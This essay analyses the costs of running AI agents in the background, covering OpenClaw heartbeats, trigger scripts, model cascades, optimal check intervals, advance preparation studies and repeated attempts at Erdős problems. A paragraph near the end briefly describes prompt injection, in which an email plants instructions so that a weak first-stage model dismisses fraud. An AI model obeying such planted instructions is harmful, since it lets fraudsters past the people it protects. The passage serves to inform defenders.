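OpenAI's Pulse comes closer to pure background work, because users don't have to ask for each result. Each night, this ChatGPT feature researches subjects it selects from a user's earlier chats and feedback, then presents its findings the next morning. OpenAI launched it in September 2025, at first only for subscribers to its $200 Pro plan using the mobile app. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that some new features would start with Pro subscribers because of their computing costs. The company said it would bring Pulse to the $20 Plus plan next and hoped to offer it to everyone eventually.

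A nightly report is awkward to include in a cheap subscription, as a rough calculation shows. If the model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each report, Opus 5.5 would cost $1 a night at list prices, or $30 a month, which is more than a $20 subscriber pays for the whole service. Haiku 5.5 would cost 2.5 cents a night, provided each prompt stayed under 100,000 tokens. A developer could afford to give everyone the Haiku version, but fewer people might read it.

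Subscribers also have limited time to read overnight research in the morning. They want the answers to questions they have asked, but may open only one of five reports they didn't request. If so, each report they read costs five times the per-report figure.

### Work that can wait

Unlike urgent work, much background work can wait until chips are free. A company that sells a chatbot needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of them are used less at three in the morning. Inference Magazine puts electricity at 10 to 15 per cent of the total cost of owning AI chips, so a company that has already paid for a chip can profitably run it for a small fraction of the usual price. If no customer needs the chip at that hour, the opportunity cost of using it for background work may be close to zero.

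Anthropic and OpenAI halve their prices for this kind of work. A customer submits a batch of requests and the developer returns the answers within 24 hours. The discounted price for Opus 5.5 is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Some monitoring tasks can use this discount if the operator gives up constant watching. The family's bank watcher cost about $300 a month without a cache when it checked every half hour. If it reviewed the day's transactions once a night, reading the same amount of text per check, it would cost 10.5 cents a night, or about $3 a month. The family would learn of a wrongful charge up to a day or two later, which hardly matters if the bank refunds it anyway. Accepting a delay meets most of the objection about scarce compute for tasks like this one, but not for a copy that has to stop an intruder before morning.

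Long jobs are also a poor fit for delayed processing, because each step depends on the one before it. An agent that needs 50 calls to finish a piece of research could take 50 days in the worst case, if it waits 24 hours for each call. Delayed processing suits thousands of separate questions that a program can submit together. Gwern's search for connections between pairs of texts consists of such questions, at least until the good ideas from one round are used in the next.

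The supply of idle chips is limited too. If customers leave a fifth of a developer's capacity unused on average, filling all of it would add only a quarter to the work the chips already do. A developer with users in many time zones may have less to spare, because their busy hours fall at different times. Research can also use the idle chips. Inference Magazine argues that a chief scientist whose chips for experiments are not fully busy should try very hard to fill them, and experiments can run at night as easily as background copies can. If research takes 60 per cent of a developer's capacity, as Dylan Patel believes, background copies still have to compete with valuable experiments for the chips that customers leave idle at night.

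The size of the discount is consistent with this. If chips sat idle every night, a developer could cut the price of flexible work by far more than half and still cover the electricity. A 50 per cent discount suggests that flexible work is cheaper to serve but that the capacity for it is not free, although developers may simply see no need to charge less. Once background copies use all the spare capacity in quiet hours, someone must buy more chips to run any further copies, and the work those copies do must be worth the full cost of the chips.

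## The view that cheaper programs will do the watching

People who build agents often have a capable model write a short script to do the watching, or hand the job to a small model. The capable model then stops until a trigger calls it. A trigger is a rule, event or schedule that takes little compute and determines when to call the model, such as the arrival of an email or the failure of a test. Both of the views so far assume that a capable model has to keep checking. If most background work can rely on triggers instead, people could have a great deal watched while the best models did hardly any of the watching, and a shortage of chips would matter much less.

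OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent, created by Peter Steinberger, that can read and act on a user's email, calendar and messages. Its heartbeat began as a repeated call to a capable model, and its developers have since documented cheaper ways to do the same work. The agent runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, while the model behind it usually runs in an AI developer's data centre.

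### The heartbeat

OpenClaw's heartbeat is a regular check for anything that needs attention. OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation describes each check as a full agent turn, in which the model can read files, use tools and take several steps. The heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. OpenClaw prompts the model to read a short checklist, which might include a line such as "anything urgent in inboxes?", and to reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needs doing. OpenClaw discards that reply, so the user never sees it.

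By default, the check runs in the agent's main conversation, so the model has to read the whole history before it can conclude that nothing has happened. OpenClaw estimates that this takes about 100,000 tokens. On Opus 5.5, reading them costs 40 cents per check, or about $19 a day without caching, and the cost rises as the user talks to the agent more.

The best-known example comes from Benjamin De Kraker, an OpenClaw user whose post on X appears in the LessWrong essay *Unless That Claw Is the Famous OpenClaw*. He put $20 into his Anthropic account around midnight, and the balance was zero when he woke up. He estimated that the agent had run at least 25 heartbeats at 75 cents each and that ordinary conversation had used the rest. For each heartbeat, Claude Opus processed about 120,000 tokens, in effect to determine that it was still night.

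De Kraker's empty balance is firmer evidence than his breakdown of the charges, which is an estimate. Twenty-five checks at half-hour intervals would take about 12 hours, which is long for one night. His price per check is plausible, though. If Opus cost $5 per million input tokens, as it did later that spring, 120,000 tokens would cost 60 cents at the normal rate and exactly 75 cents at the rate for writing to the five-minute cache. He may have been paying extra to store a history that expired before each check. Notebookcheck's *From hype to wallet drain*, a press report from February 2026, extrapolates from his figures to about $250 a week for the idle checks alone.

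The computer's clock could have provided the answer for free. By April, OpenClaw let users restrict heartbeats to certain hours, and it skipped the check if the checklist was empty. Users could also start each heartbeat in a fresh conversation, which cut the input to 2,000–5,000 tokens per heartbeat and the cost to about 40 cents to $1 a day on Opus 5.5. Much of De Kraker's loss therefore came from a wasteful default, and he could have used a capable model for the checks at a small fraction of the price.

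### Scheduled jobs and triggers

Later in 2026 OpenClaw's developers retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the software converts each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job that the user can edit, switch off or delete. A job can have its own model and active hours. It can wait until the agent is idle, so it doesn't delay work the user requested, and skip a run when its checklist is empty. Most of this already existed in some form. For example, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, an intermediate version of the documentation, describes heartbeats that deferred to other scheduled work.

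OpenClaw's developers have made it easy to replace the capable model with something cheaper, but they haven't made this the default. A new installation still gets a "Proactive check", which calls a model in the main conversation every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different starting interval. The check runs even if its checklist is missing, though not if the checklist is empty.

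OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes the cheaper replacement, a condition script that the scheduler runs as often as every 30 seconds. The script checks something, compares the result with the previous one, and calls the model only if its condition holds. In OpenClaw's example, the script follows the automated tests on a proposed change to a program and calls the model when their status changes. It can make up to 2,880 checks a day with no charge for tokens. Calling Opus 5.5 that many times, at the 21 cents per check used earlier, would cost about $605.

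Other jobs never call a model. An operator can have OpenClaw run a fixed command every 15 minutes and send the output to a chat, according to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes a similar "no-agent mode" in the company's Hermes agent. A script can also do just part of the job. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* gives a recipe for watching a website: a script fetches the page and finds what has changed, and the model then judges whether the change matters. This gives the model less to read, but Hermes still calls it on every run.

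Few users will write scripts for their own errands. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes how its agent offers to turn a request into a scheduled job after a user has made it several times. If the user agrees, the agent creates the job, runs it once as a test, and removes it if the test fails. The job may still call a model each time it runs, so this saves the user effort but may not save tokens.

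A very simple script would replace most of the model's checks on the family's bank account. Suppose the family makes three transactions a day. A script can check the account every half hour and call Opus 5.5 only when a new transaction appears. The model then runs three times a day instead of 48, which costs 63 cents instead of $10, or 9 cents with the shorter context of 5,000 tokens. The model still checks every transaction and skips only the runs that would have found nothing new.

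### Paying a model once to write a program

Some tasks need many steps every time, even when the steps are always the same. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, examines agents that operate websites, for example by copying names and addresses from a business directory. Such an agent usually calls the model at every step to read the page and choose the next click. Its cost is therefore:

number of runs × steps per run × tokens per step × price per token

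In Chundru's example, an agent collects details from 500 profiles, taking five steps per profile and reading 20,000 tokens at each step, for a total of 2,500 calls and 50 million tokens. He puts the bill at $150, which implies a price of $3 per million tokens. If caching and similar measures save 90 per cent, the bill falls to $15. He calls the problem the "Rerun Crisis" because every run spends money on working out a procedure the agent has already found.

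His alternative borrows from how software is compiled. A first program strips the web page down to its meaningful structure. A capable model reads the result once and writes a complete plan of clicks, loops and fields to copy. A person reviews the plan, and then an ordinary program runs it as often as necessary without calling the model again. If a change to the website breaks the plan, the program stops, and someone corrects the plan or asks the model to repair it.

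Chundru measured the cost of writing one plan with five models, which ranged from 0.2 cents with Qwen3 Coder Next to 9.2 cents with Claude Opus 4.6. He estimates that one uncached run of the agent costs 30 cents, so even the most expensive plan pays for itself on the first run. If human review takes five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, it adds $2.50, and that plan pays for itself on the ninth run, or on the 87th if caching has already made the agent ten times cheaper. The added cost matters little for a job that runs every half hour, but it makes the approach uneconomic for many small errands.

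The models produced a usable plan in 46 of 50 attempts at copying business listings, 47 of 50 at identifying the software behind a website, and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. When the plans ran, Chundru reports correct results 98, 96 and 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 90 per cent for the first two tasks and 76 per cent for forms. The form-filling result is especially uncertain. It comes from only ten attempts, and 95 per cent cannot be a share of eight plans, so Chundru must have counted something smaller, such as runs or fields. He left two cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, out of his comparison because they failed too often.

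Chundru's claimed saving of up to 1,500 times compares a measured cost with an estimated one. He works for Selfotix, and he tested the method on private business websites, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. He also leaves automatic repair to future work and offers no data for his belief that sites seldom change enough to need it. Even so, the basic saving on work that repeats exactly is hard to dispute, because a program that makes no model calls has no token bill. A fixed plan can copy new transactions from a bank's website, but it can't be used to check whether the family made them.

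### A cheap first look

When the watching itself takes some judgment, a small model can take the first look and pass on only what seems suspicious. Engineers call this a cascade. Since every case gets the cheap check and some also get the costly one, the average cost is:

cost per check = cheap check + share passed on × costly check

If a small model's check costs $0.0002, a capable model's check costs $0.20 and the small model passes on 1 per cent of cases, the average cost per case is $0.0002 + 0.01 × $0.20 = $0.0022. That is about one-ninetieth of the cost of using the capable model every time. The average depends much more on the share of cases passed on than on the price of the small model's check, because most of the money still goes to the capable model. Making the small model's check free would save only another 9 per cent.

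| Share passed on | Average cost per check | Saving compared with always using the capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.0004 | 500 times |
| 1% | $0.0022 | 91 times |
| 10% | $0.0202 | 10 times |
| 50% | $0.1002 | 2 times |

A first stage that flags half of all cases saves little. Making it stricter would save more, but the formula doesn't account for the cases it wrongly dismisses. The capable model never sees those cases, so it can't correct the mistakes, however good it is.

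Suppose a small model passes 80 per cent of real problems to a capable model, which recognises 90 per cent of those it receives. Together they catch 72 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the capable model alone. The loss is smaller if the capable model would also have missed most of the problems the small one misses. A family with one wrongful charge a month and a check every half hour makes 1,440 checks a month. The cascade costs about $3 and the capable model alone costs $288, so the family saves $285 a month and misses an extra 0.18 problems on average. The cascade is better if a missed problem costs less than about $1,580. It suits a $50 charge, but a company that could lose a million dollars to an undetected theft should use the capable model for every check or find a much better first stage.

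OpenClaw recommends lighter models for summaries, sorting and status checks, and lets the user name a stronger model to take over when the first one fails. This guards against a crash or an unavailable service, but if the lighter model reads a fraudulent message and reports no problem, the run counts as a success and the stronger model never starts.

### What nobody thought to look for

A trigger that a person or model has to define in advance can also miss dangers they didn't anticipate. A rule that flags charges over $200 will miss a subscription that rises by 50 cents every month. A script that runs only when a new transaction appears won't detect a missing salary payment, because there is no transaction to start it.

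Broader triggers partly address this objection. A script can wake the model for any change, as OpenClaw's example does with test results, and a second rule can wake it when an expected event is late. A capable model could write dozens of such rules in one session. But each added rule tends to raise the share of cases passed to the model, and the full set still covers only what someone thought to check.

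Scripts also break. OpenClaw's guide to schedules warns that a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken". If a bank redesigns its website, a badly written script may report no new transactions for months. A capable model reading the same page would probably notice something was wrong. The operator can guard against silent failures by having the script raise an alarm whenever it can't get an answer, though this will cause some false alarms.

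Another reply is to send a small random sample of the dismissed cases to the capable model to find out what the first stage is missing. Sampling 1 per cent in the example would nearly double the average cost, to $0.0042 per check, which is still 48 times cheaper than using the capable model throughout. OpenClaw doesn't present this as a feature, but a user can force a job to run without its condition script, so a program could start such runs at random.

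A sample reveals more when the operator is watching many similar things. In the family's case, the small model wrongly dismisses one charge every five months, so a 1 per cent sample would include such a mistake about once in 40 years. A bank watching 100,000 similar accounts would have 20,000 wrongly dismissed charges a month, and the sample would include about 200 of them. The bank could use those to improve its first stage. The family would do better with the 10-cent nightly review described earlier, which would also catch the rising subscription.

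Triggers work well for modelling, because a forecast needs no revision until new facts arrive. They help much less with searching for ideas, because two old pieces of text can be related without any new event to prompt a comparison. A small model that filtered out unlikely pairs might also discard the distant connections that Gwern hopes to find.

Steinberger's own project is the clearest example of work that triggers miss. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), he describes running about 100 copies of OpenAI's Codex to review every proposed change to OpenClaw and every reported problem. A copy may later find that a fix also resolves a problem reported six months earlier, and close the old report. A script could start a review whenever a new report arrives, but it could hardly identify which old reports a particular fix had resolved.

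PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* reports 7.6 million requests, which works out at 17 cents each and about $435 a day for each copy. Steinberger now works at OpenAI, and the headline calls the tokens a perk, so he probably doesn't pay for them like an ordinary customer. He wants to learn how people would build software "if tokens don't matter". So far his answer is closer to the first view, in which capable copies read everything, while cheap triggers appeal mainly to people who have to pay for tokens.

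### Small models on the user's own computer

A small model running on a computer the user already owns has no charge per token, so it could read everything instead of waiting for a rule to trigger it. OpenClaw gives Llama 3.2 1B as an example of a cheaper model for heartbeats. That model has about a billion weights, compared with hundreds of billions or more in the largest models, and can run on an ordinary laptop.

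The practical evidence is mixed. In *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a developer who had spent more than $400 on Claude in one week describes handing simple tasks to a local model. He found that choosing which tasks to hand over "isn't magical yet". OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* introduced a guided set-up that picks a suitable local model for the user's computer and tests whether it can use tools, which it needs for tasks such as opening an inbox. On a computer with only an ordinary processor, a reply can take several minutes, which is fast enough for a check every half hour but not for one every 30 seconds.

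Memory is a limit too. OpenClaw warns that some local models have room for only 32,000 tokens, about a third of the conversation that a heartbeat reads by default. Such a model needs a fresh conversation and a short checklist, so it can watch for urgent emails but can't easily judge whether an email matters based on what the user said last month.

Using a local model for these checks may save little money. Checking every half hour with Haiku 5.5 and a 5,000-token context would cost about 4 cents a day. A local model that draws an extra 50 watts for five minutes per check would use 0.2 kilowatt-hours a day, which also costs about 4 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who bought a $600 computer for the purpose, as many early OpenClaw users did to run the agent, would add 55 cents a day over three years. Privacy is a better reason to use a local model, because the family's bank records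 stay in the house. A local model also keeps working if a developer raises its prices or tightens its limits.

OpenClaw recommends small models for routine checks but gives no figures for how often they miss something a capable model would catch. That miss rate largely determines whether a cascade is worth using, and it probably varies widely between tasks. Operators can measure it only on their own cases, by running both models on the same few thousand messages and comparing the results.

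Testing the watcher on ordinary messages would still understate the danger from people who want to get past it. An email can contain instructions meant for the model that reads it, a trick called prompt injection. Rahul Sood, quoted in *Unless That Claw Is the Famous OpenClaw*, pointed out that the agent's documentation recommended Opus 4.5 partly because it resisted such tricks better. In a cascade, the weakest model reads every message first, so a fraudster only has to get that model to dismiss the email. The capable model, which might have recognised the fraud, then never receives it.

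## How much each extra check, hour or copy adds

An extra check is worth only what it adds to the earlier ones, however little it costs. A shop's website, for example, is unlikely to have broken in the minute since the last check. An assistant that prepares answers overnight starts with the questions its owner will probably ask and soon reaches those that will probably never come up. A search for new ideas finds the easy ones first. How quickly these returns fall determines how many copies would be worth running even if chips were plentiful.

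### The best interval between checks

Take a small online shop whose payment page breaks about once a month, or once every 720 hours. The shop loses $50 in sales for every hour until someone notices, and a copy can check the page for 20 cents. If it checks every T hours, a fault begins on average halfway between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours. The shop's average cost per hour is then:

c/T + λLT/2

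Here c is the cost of a check, λ is the number of faults per hour and L is the loss per hour until detection. Checking less often lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c/(λL))

For the shop, this comes to 2.4 hours. Over a 30-day month, it would spend $60 on checks and lose another $60 in sales. Checking more often would reduce the lost sales, but each extra check would cost more than it saved.

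| Interval | Checks a month | Cost of checks | Expected lost sales | Sales saved by one more check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 30 | $6 | $600 | $19 |
| 2.4 hours | 300 | $60 | $60 | $0.20 |
| 30 minutes | 1,440 | $288 | $12.50 | $0.009 |
| 1 minute | 43,200 | $8,640 | $0.42 | $0.00001 |

If the price of a check falls a hundredfold, which is about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Haiku 5.5, the best interval shrinks only tenfold, to 14.4 minutes, because it is proportional to the square root of the price. The shop buys ten times as many checks, but its spending on them still falls from $60 a month to $6.

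Engineers face the same choice with standby pumps and alarms, which can fail without anyone noticing until the next inspection. The standard inspection model in reliability theory, the study of how equipment fails, assumes that faults occur at random at a constant rate. The best interval T then solves e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/L. When faults are much rarer than checks, the simple formula gives almost the same answer. For the shop, the difference is about five seconds.

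Both versions assume that the loss builds up steadily, but it often doesn't. For example, a wrongful charge that the bank will refund costs the family nothing until the deadline for claims passes.

Other losses happen all at once. Imagine a thief who gets into a firm's bank account once in ten years on average and needs ten minutes to move $5,000 out for good. A check helps only if it falls within those ten minutes. Each extra check adds equally to the chance of catching the theft until the checks are ten minutes apart, and any beyond that add nothing. Up to that point, each check saves about 1 cent on average. At 20 cents a check the firm should make none, but at 0.2 cents it should make 144 a day, for about $105 a year.

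The formula also assumes that a check always catches an existing fault. If each check has a 50% chance of catching it, and misses are independent, the shop should check every 1.4 hours instead of every 2.4. Checking more often doesn't help if the copy misses the same kind of fault every time, or if the shopkeeper reads alerts only in the morning.

The cost of a check can depend on the interval between checks. With Anthropic's one-hour cache, the half-hourly watcher described earlier costs about $40 a month on Opus 5.5. Using that watcher would bring the shop's total cost, including lost sales, to about $53, less than half the $120 it pays at the interval that seemed best.

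A fixed interval wastes checks in quiet periods too. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could learn when to check in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*. They trained small neural networks to play Atari video games. The standard version chose an action 12 times per second. The modified version could repeat an action for up to eight times as long before checking the screen again, and it was penalized for every decision.

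The modified version learned to make 3.4 times fewer decisions on average, and it scored higher in 75 per cent of the 46 games. In the worst case its score was 30 per cent lower. How often it looked varied between games and with the situation within a game. This is good evidence that much routine looking is unnecessary when a program gets constant feedback. A program watching one shop with one fault a month would have far too few examples to learn from, although a company that watches 100,000 shops might have enough.

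### Preparing before anyone asks

Preparing for a question is useful only if someone later asks it. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters using school and competition mathematics. They split each problem into its background and its question. In one problem, the background described a game in which two players take counters from a pile, and the question was how many pile sizes would let the second player always win. A model first read only the background and wrote down any inferences that might be useful. Later it received these notes together with the question.

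With notes prepared before the question arrived, models typically reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens afterwards, although OpenAI's o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the school problems and 18 per cent on the competition problems, but the extra effort soon stopped helping. Five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten. On the school problems, a model that could think at length after the question arrived did slightly better without any notes, perhaps because they contained so much irrelevant material.

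The researchers also used a separate model to estimate how likely each question was, given its background. They sorted the school problems into five groups by this estimate and found that preparation helped most in the group with the most predictable questions. A stronger model may predict questions better, but it also needs less help answering them.

Preparing once for several questions spreads the cost. With ten questions about the same background, Lin and colleagues found that preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting, which is generous to preparation. The number of questions needed to recover the cost is:

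tokens spent preparing ÷ (tokens saved per answer × price ratio)

A model might use 10,000 tokens to prepare and save 800 on each answer. If tokens for immediate answers cost ten times as much as tokens for work that can wait, the preparation pays for itself after two questions. Anthropic and OpenAI charge only twice as much for immediate answers, so it takes seven questions. A lawyer asking about one contract all day could easily reach seven, but a family planning a single holiday might not.

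In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested preparation in whole conversations. Their system, ProAct, uses the time between a user's messages to predict what the user will want next. It scores each prediction for relevance, timeliness and how much new information it would add, then searches for material on the best ones. It tells the user the result at once, keeps it for a later reply or stores it silently. For example, if someone has just scheduled a project review, ProAct might outline the slides.

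The researchers created 200 fictional scenarios in 40 subject areas, each with a sheet of facts and an ordered list of things a user would want to know. A language model played the user and skipped any question the assistant had already answered, and another model judged the replies. The researchers compared ProAct with an assistant that does nothing between messages and a version that searches between messages without first predicting what the user will want.

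| Average per scenario | No preparation | Search without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until the user has all essential information | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user has to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Predictable needs met before the user asks | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens for background work | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

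ProAct needed 14.8 per cent fewer turns than the assistant that did nothing between messages. Searching without prediction used 69,800 tokens and saved the user almost no effort, which suggests that background work without a particular target may add little.

ProAct's preparation spared the user about one question per conversation. At Opus 5.5 prices, 111,800 tokens of preparation would cost from 45 cents if all were input to $2.24 if all were output, which is about what a worker paid $30 an hour earns in one to five minutes. With Haiku 5.5, the same tokens would cost between 1 and 6 cents, so preparation would be worth the money even if it saved only a few seconds, provided the small model predicted as well. The experiment used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

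On 50 of the scenarios, the researchers varied how many background searches ProAct could make. With a limit of four, it met 25.3 per cent of the predictable needs before the user asked, and with a limit of 16 it met 43.2 per cent. The first four searches therefore added about 6 percentage points each on average, and the next twelve about 1.5 each. The number of turns did not fall steadily as the limit rose, because the later searches mostly served less important needs.

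The test favors preparation because the researchers wrote its scenarios so that many needs follow from earlier ones, while real people change the subject. Even so, in 82 of the 192 scenarios where ProAct anticipated at least one need, the user had to ask at least as often as without preparation. In one scenario about museum conservation, ProAct covered only 7 of the user's 14 needs, while the assistant that did no preparation covered all 14.

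Another comparison by Hu and colleagues weakens the case for working between messages. They tested a simpler assistant that reread the whole fact sheet at every turn before deciding whether to offer something. It met only 2 per cent of the predictable needs in advance, yet it finished in 7.15 turns, achieving four-fifths of ProAct's improvement. An assistant that can fit all the relevant facts into its context may therefore gain little from preparing between messages. Preparation should matter more when the material is slow to find or too large to reread for every reply.

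The break-even rule for checks also applies to drafting replies in advance. If a draft costs 10 cents and would save the landlord $2 worth of time, it is worth making when the chance that the letter will arrive is above 5 per cent. At 1 cent a draft, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. A cheaper model therefore makes more replies worth drafting, but most of the additional drafts go unread.

### Repeated attempts at hard problems

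A hard problem can use far more computing than a broken payment page. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of such problems, chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

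Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. The number of solved problems rose from two to five, and the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. Including failures, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three roughly $70,000 each.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
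| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | none |

If each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in three chance of solving a problem, three attempts will solve it 70 per cent of the time and six attempts 91 per cent. The third attempt adds 15 percentage points and the sixth adds only 4, because by the sixth an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded.

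Returns fall faster across a whole set of problems, because repeated attempts solve the easy ones and leave the hard ones. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent, but solved only five of the 68 problems. Most of its successes came from two problems that it solved on every attempt. If every problem had offered the same 7 per cent chance per attempt, spreading the attempts evenly would have solved about 13. Epoch AI warns that the attempts followed no fixed protocol, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of more attempts from that of larger budgets.

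The same pattern appeared when AI was much weaker at mathematics. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1 to 2 per cent, and that the successes were mostly on the easier problems.

Another test shows how quickly the price of an extra solution can climb. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that uses Astra but does much more computing, solved nine for $1,888. Astra's solutions cost about $5 each, while each of the two extra solutions cost about an additional $926. Someone who needs a particular theorem might pay that, but a firm searching for any useful result should first try the cheaper method on more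 problems.

Waiting for a better model can also be cheaper than running more copies of the current one. In First Proof's previous round, ProofCouncil solved seven of ten problems for $3,200. Astra has now reached the same score by itself for about a ninetieth of the cost, although on different problems. Progress on the Erdős set has also been fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI doesn't report how many failed attempts it took to produce those proofs.

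The argument for waiting until prices fall is unusually strong for background search. A firm can run a speculative search six months later at a lower price, but a shop needs to know today whether its payment page works. The exception is when the first to find something gets most of the benefit.

### How an automatic test keeps extra attempts useful

Epoch AI could run 172 unsuccessful attempts partly because nobody had to read them. Models in its test must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a separate program checks whether the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement in question. One success among a thousand attempts is enough, because the checker will find it.

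Without such a test, the operator has a thousand answers and no sure way to tell which one is right. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, more attempts make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. Asking experts to judge the answers restores some of the value of extra attempts, but each attempt gives them more to read. First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems.

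Writing a solution that a program can check may take a lot of work, though. When an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines prove a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Few background tasks have a reliable automatic test. A program can check whether rewritten software runs faster and still gives the right results, or whether a cheaper holiday route is available at the quoted price. It can also confirm some software flaws by reproducing the failure. No program can check whether a business idea is good or whether a forecast for next year is correct. Gwern's daydreaming loop uses a second model to judge the first model's ideas, so its returns depend on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

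### Why copies repeat one another's mistakes

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they share gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning. Two copies that read the same text produce different output only because the software picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. This randomness can lead one copy to a useful approach that another missed, but it can't supply knowledge that neither has.

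Suppose one copy misses 10 per cent of the faults in a company's server logs. If two copies made independent mistakes, together they would miss only 1 per cent. But if half of the missed faults are of a kind that the model never detects, a second copy reduces the share missed to about 5.3 per cent and a third to about 5.0 per cent, and no number of further copies can reduce it below 5 per cent.

Forecasts have the same problem. Averaging several forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all of them share. If each forecast has a typical error σ (measured as a standard deviation) and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is:

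σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table applies this to the bakery, assuming that a single forecast of bread sales is typically off by 20 loaves.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if their correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 loaves | 20 loaves |
| 10 | 6.3 loaves | 16.0 loaves |
| 100 | 2.0 loaves | 15.5 loaves |

The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, but the true figure is unlikely to be near zero. Some of the shared error comes from the model, and some from events that can't be predicted from the available information. For example, if a coach party decides in the morning to stop in the village, no number of copies could have foreseen it from the order book the night before.

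Unlike extra runs, new facts reduce this shared error. One forecast revised after a large order arrives is likely to be more useful than a hundred made before it. The bakery decides how much to bake only once a night, so it benefits only from the last revision before that decision. A trader who can act at any moment has more use for constant revision, but loses the advantage once rivals run similar models on the same news.

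Operators can make copies more useful by giving them different information, instructions or underlying models. In First Proof's latest round, no system solved more than nine of the ten problems, but every problem was solved by at least one system. The gain from variety was small because the best system already had a nearly perfect score. It could be larger for monitoring, where a different model might recognise faults that every copy of the first model misses.

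Organising copies into a team doesn't necessarily help. Epoch AI's set-up for the Erdős problems lets a model delegate work to other agents and keep notes between steps. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in a separate test on open conjectures about number sequences, this set-up was no more accurate than a basic agent with few tools. Teams should do better where copies can work separately, as in monitoring. But in a long proof, an early mistake that one copy passes on can mislead the rest. Agents also don't always benefit from a larger allowance, because they may stop looking for evidence well before they have used it up.

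### Which of the three views this favours

For watching, the square-root rule gives the most support to the view that cheaper programs will do the work. As checks get cheaper, operators make more of them but spend less overall, so they have little reason to use a capable model for every check. Under this rule, scarce chips are also less of an obstacle than the second view suggests. The main exception is sudden, large losses, where a lower price can make near-constant watching worthwhile when no watching was worthwhile before, much as Patel and Gwern would expect.

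The evidence on preparation fits the scarcity view better. ProAct got most of its benefit from its first few searches, so an operator who is short of chips can cut the later ones and lose little. Operators could still do a lot of preparation where users return to the same documents all day.

Running very large numbers of capable copies is most justified when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Extra attempts then remain useful even if almost all of them fail, and one valuable result can pay for thousands of failures. But each additional solution costs roughly $70,000, and a search on that scale uses enough chips to compete directly with urgent work. Forecasts are mostly better run when new information arrives than continuously, because a new fact improves a forecast more than extra runs do.

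## Whether demand grows as the price falls

If checks became a hundred times cheaper, the small shop with the faulty payment page would make ten times as many and spend a tenth as much. Total spending on watching would grow only if people found many new things worth watching.

Economists describe how buyers respond to a price with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. Suppose the price of a token falls by 10 per cent:

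- If customers buy 5 per cent more tokens, the elasticity is 0.5 and their spending falls by 5.5 per cent.
- If customers buy 20 per cent more tokens, the elasticity is 2 and their spending rises by 8 per cent.

A lower price raises total spending only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Such a rise is called the Jevons effect, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal because people would find new uses for cheaper power.

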